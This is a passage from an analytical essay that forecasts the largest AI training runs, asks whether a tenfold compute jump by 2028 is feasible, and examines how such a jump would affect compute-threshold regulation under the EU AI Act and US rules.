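| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
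|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

In the aggressive scenario, investors are convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and the largest cluster costs five times as much as in the median scenario. The assumptions about chips and run length are the same, so the largest run is also five times as large, which is only half of what a jump requires. Epoch AI first set the aggressive figure at about $2 trillion, ten times today's median, but reduced it because training all the models would have needed too much power. Even after the reduction, the scenario requires about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, compared with the roughly 100 gigawatts Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres.

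Like Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI does not model the effect of better algorithms on investment. It suggests that faster algorithmic progress could attract more money by making the next generation of models more valuable. Faster progress could also slow later investment if AI capabilities level off at some amount of effective compute, because developers would reach that point sooner. Algorithms have improved as spending has grown, which gives some support to the first possibility.

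### Whether a jump in 2028 is feasible

The table starts with Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, projects it forward three years at different growth rates, and adds a tenfold jump. The chip counts assume a 90-day training run with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The last column assumes the world's stock of chips grows 2.5x to 3.3x a year from the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

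| Growth from Grok 4 | Largest run in mid-2028 | Ten times as large | H100 equivalents needed | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x a year | 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁹ | 147 million | 37–74% |
| 3.3x | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 58 million | 15–29% |
| 2.5x | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 25 million | 6–13% |

In an earlier study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run probably feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With growth of 4.5x a year, a jump in mid-2028 would produce a run more than twice that size, at least a year early. With growth of 3.3x a year, the run would be just under that size but still early. Some of the study's limits now look too strict, so 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is better read as an estimate than as a hard ceiling.

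Data centre plans suggest that both runs would be difficult. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre now operating. The jump from the faster baseline would need 40 sites of that size, and the jump from the slower one about 16. Training with 8-bit numbers for six months would reduce these figures to 10 and 4, but the trend would also include some of those savings.

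A slower baseline makes a tenfold increase easier to reach, partly because the increase requires less compute. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2028 would be ten times the slow baseline but four times the fast one. The same applies to Kumar and Manning's model, where a tenfold increase gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the size of the largest run and still disagree about whether it was a jump, so forecasts should state the FLOP as well as the multiple.

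### Adding a jump as a probability

A forecaster who is unsure whether a jump will happen can combine two forecasts, one with a jump and one without. Suppose the baseline forecast has a typical error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two in either direction, and that the chance of a tenfold jump is 20%. The probability that the largest run is at most x times the baseline median is then

0.8 × Φ(log₁₀ x ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × Φ((log₁₀ x − 1) ÷ 0.3)

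where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above its average.

A 20% chance of a jump raises the median forecast only slightly, to about 1.25 times the baseline median. Nearly all of the lower half of the combined forecast comes from the 80% of cases without a jump, so the new median is at the 62.5th percentile of the baseline forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The 90th percentile rises much more, from 2.4 to 10 times the baseline median, because half of the jump cases, or 10% of all cases, exceed that level.

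| Chance of a tenfold jump | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 4.7 | 13 |

All values are multiples of the baseline median. The 90th percentile more than doubles when the chance of a jump rises from 10% to 20%, so a small disagreement about that chance can look like a large disagreement about compute. If forecasters published their probability of a jump alongside their range, readers could see where the disagreement comes from.

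The 20% is an illustration rather than an estimate. The argument from better AI to a larger training run has five steps, and to reach 20% overall, a forecaster would need to think each step is about 72% likely if the earlier steps hold. METR asked about effective compute in its survey, so the results can't be used to get a better figure.

An error of 0.3 orders of magnitude is probably too small for a forecast several years ahead. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This measurement error alone is 0.34 orders of magnitude. In Kumar and Manning's model, uncertainty about the largest model's share adds about 0.25 orders of magnitude, not counting uncertainty about growth.

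If the baseline error is 0.5, a 20% chance of a jump raises the 90th percentile from 4.4 to 12 times the baseline median. The range is wider than with the smaller error, but the jump accounts for less of it, so a forecaster who was already very uncertain has less reason to change the forecast.

The jump should also be no larger than the chip supply allows. If growth continues at 4.5x a year and no run in mid-2028 can exceed 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the largest feasible jump is 4.4 times the baseline. Replacing the tenfold jump with this one reduces the 90th percentile from 10 to about 4.7.

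The timing of a jump also matters, especially for a one-off jump from moving existing chips, because the trend soon catches up. If the trend grows 4.5x a year, a record set at ten times the trend is 4.7 times the trend after six months, 2.2 times after a year and about level with it after 18 months. A one-off jump in early 2027 would therefore hardly affect a forecast of the largest run by December 2028. The forecaster needs the chance of a one-off jump in roughly the 18 months before the forecast date, which is smaller than the chance of one at any time before that date.

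### A slowing baseline

The slower ordinary growth is, the longer the trend would take to catch up after a jump, and the longer a forecast made before the jump would stay wrong. A tenfold jump would put the record nearly two years ahead of the trend if growth were 3.3x a year, and more than three years ahead if it were 2x.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They built a record of OpenAI's research and training compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then extended it to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

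They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. If time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. On OpenAI's projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 rather than 2029. If the measure required success 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

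The same model gives an estimate of how much a jump would help. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose training methods stay nearly the same as compute grows. Time horizon rose by about 0.45% for each 1% increase in training compute. A tenfold jump with the same algorithms would therefore make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At their starting rate, where the time horizon doubles every seven months, that is less than a year of progress, even though the jump equals 18 months of growth in compute.

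The jump would also slow algorithmic progress if the chips came from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, though the uncertainty is very large. At that rate, stopping all experiments for 90 days would mean missing a gain of about 1.4x in algorithmic efficiency. A training run ten times larger than planned would more than make up for that, but one only slightly larger would not.

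The model assumes that research labour doesn't limit progress, so millions of AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. It therefore rules out a software explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers contribute. In that version, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep growing slows time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They don't try a version in which AI supplies the labour, the case that matters most for self-improvement.

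The evidence for a constant 0.45% is also limited. It comes from two model families, and the gains seem to shrink at the largest sizes. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for shrinking gains, the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven. A jump would then have a smaller effect too, because each further tenfold increase in compute would add less to the time horizon.

### Rules that depend on training compute

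Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that might pose systemic risks. The US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators in both the EU and the US could change these figures, so the legal thresholds may be different by the time someone applies the forecasts below.

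Kumar and Manning compare such fixed thresholds with thresholds relative to the largest run, such as one that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. A fixed threshold covers more models every year because ordinary training runs keep growing. The relative threshold covers about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan.

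A jump by one developer would reverse this advantage. Suppose one company trains a model ten times as large as any other, while everyone else continues as before. The table uses Kumar and Manning's median forecasts.

| Rule | New models covered in a normal year | Yearly rate just after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 48 in 2028 | one more at most |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | about 34 in 2028 | one more at most |
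| Within a factor of 3 of the largest run | 6–8 | only the jump itself |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 | only the jump itself, or very few more |
| Within a factor of 30 | 20–24 | 7–9 |

The jump barely changes the number of models above the fixed thresholds, because the company would probably have trained a model above them anyway. Under the factor-of-ten rule, the cutoff rises to the size of the previous record, so models that needed oversight the day before no longer do. The rule starts to cover other developers' models again as their training runs grow. If those runs grow 4.5x a year, the rule would cover about half the usual number of models after nine months and the full number after 18.

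Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its closeness to the frontier. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring distance from the fifth-largest run instead of the largest, or by combining a relative threshold with a fixed one.

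A relative threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. If a regulator overestimated it by a factor of two, the cutoff for every developer would be twice as high as intended. Estimates based on benchmark scores would not help much with recent models. Epoch AI does not use them for reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

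A jump in software would be a larger problem for fixed thresholds. If self-improving AI made algorithms ten times as efficient, a developer could train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would stay the same or fall, while the number with capabilities that previously required that much compute would rise sharply. This already happens slowly. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

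Frequent upgrades could also let a developer avoid a rule that applies to each new model. Epoch AI cites EU guidelines under which a modified model counts as new only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A developer with a self-improving AI might upgrade one model ten times, using 30% of the original compute each time. Total training compute would reach four times the original, but if regulators judged each upgrade separately, none would count as a new model.
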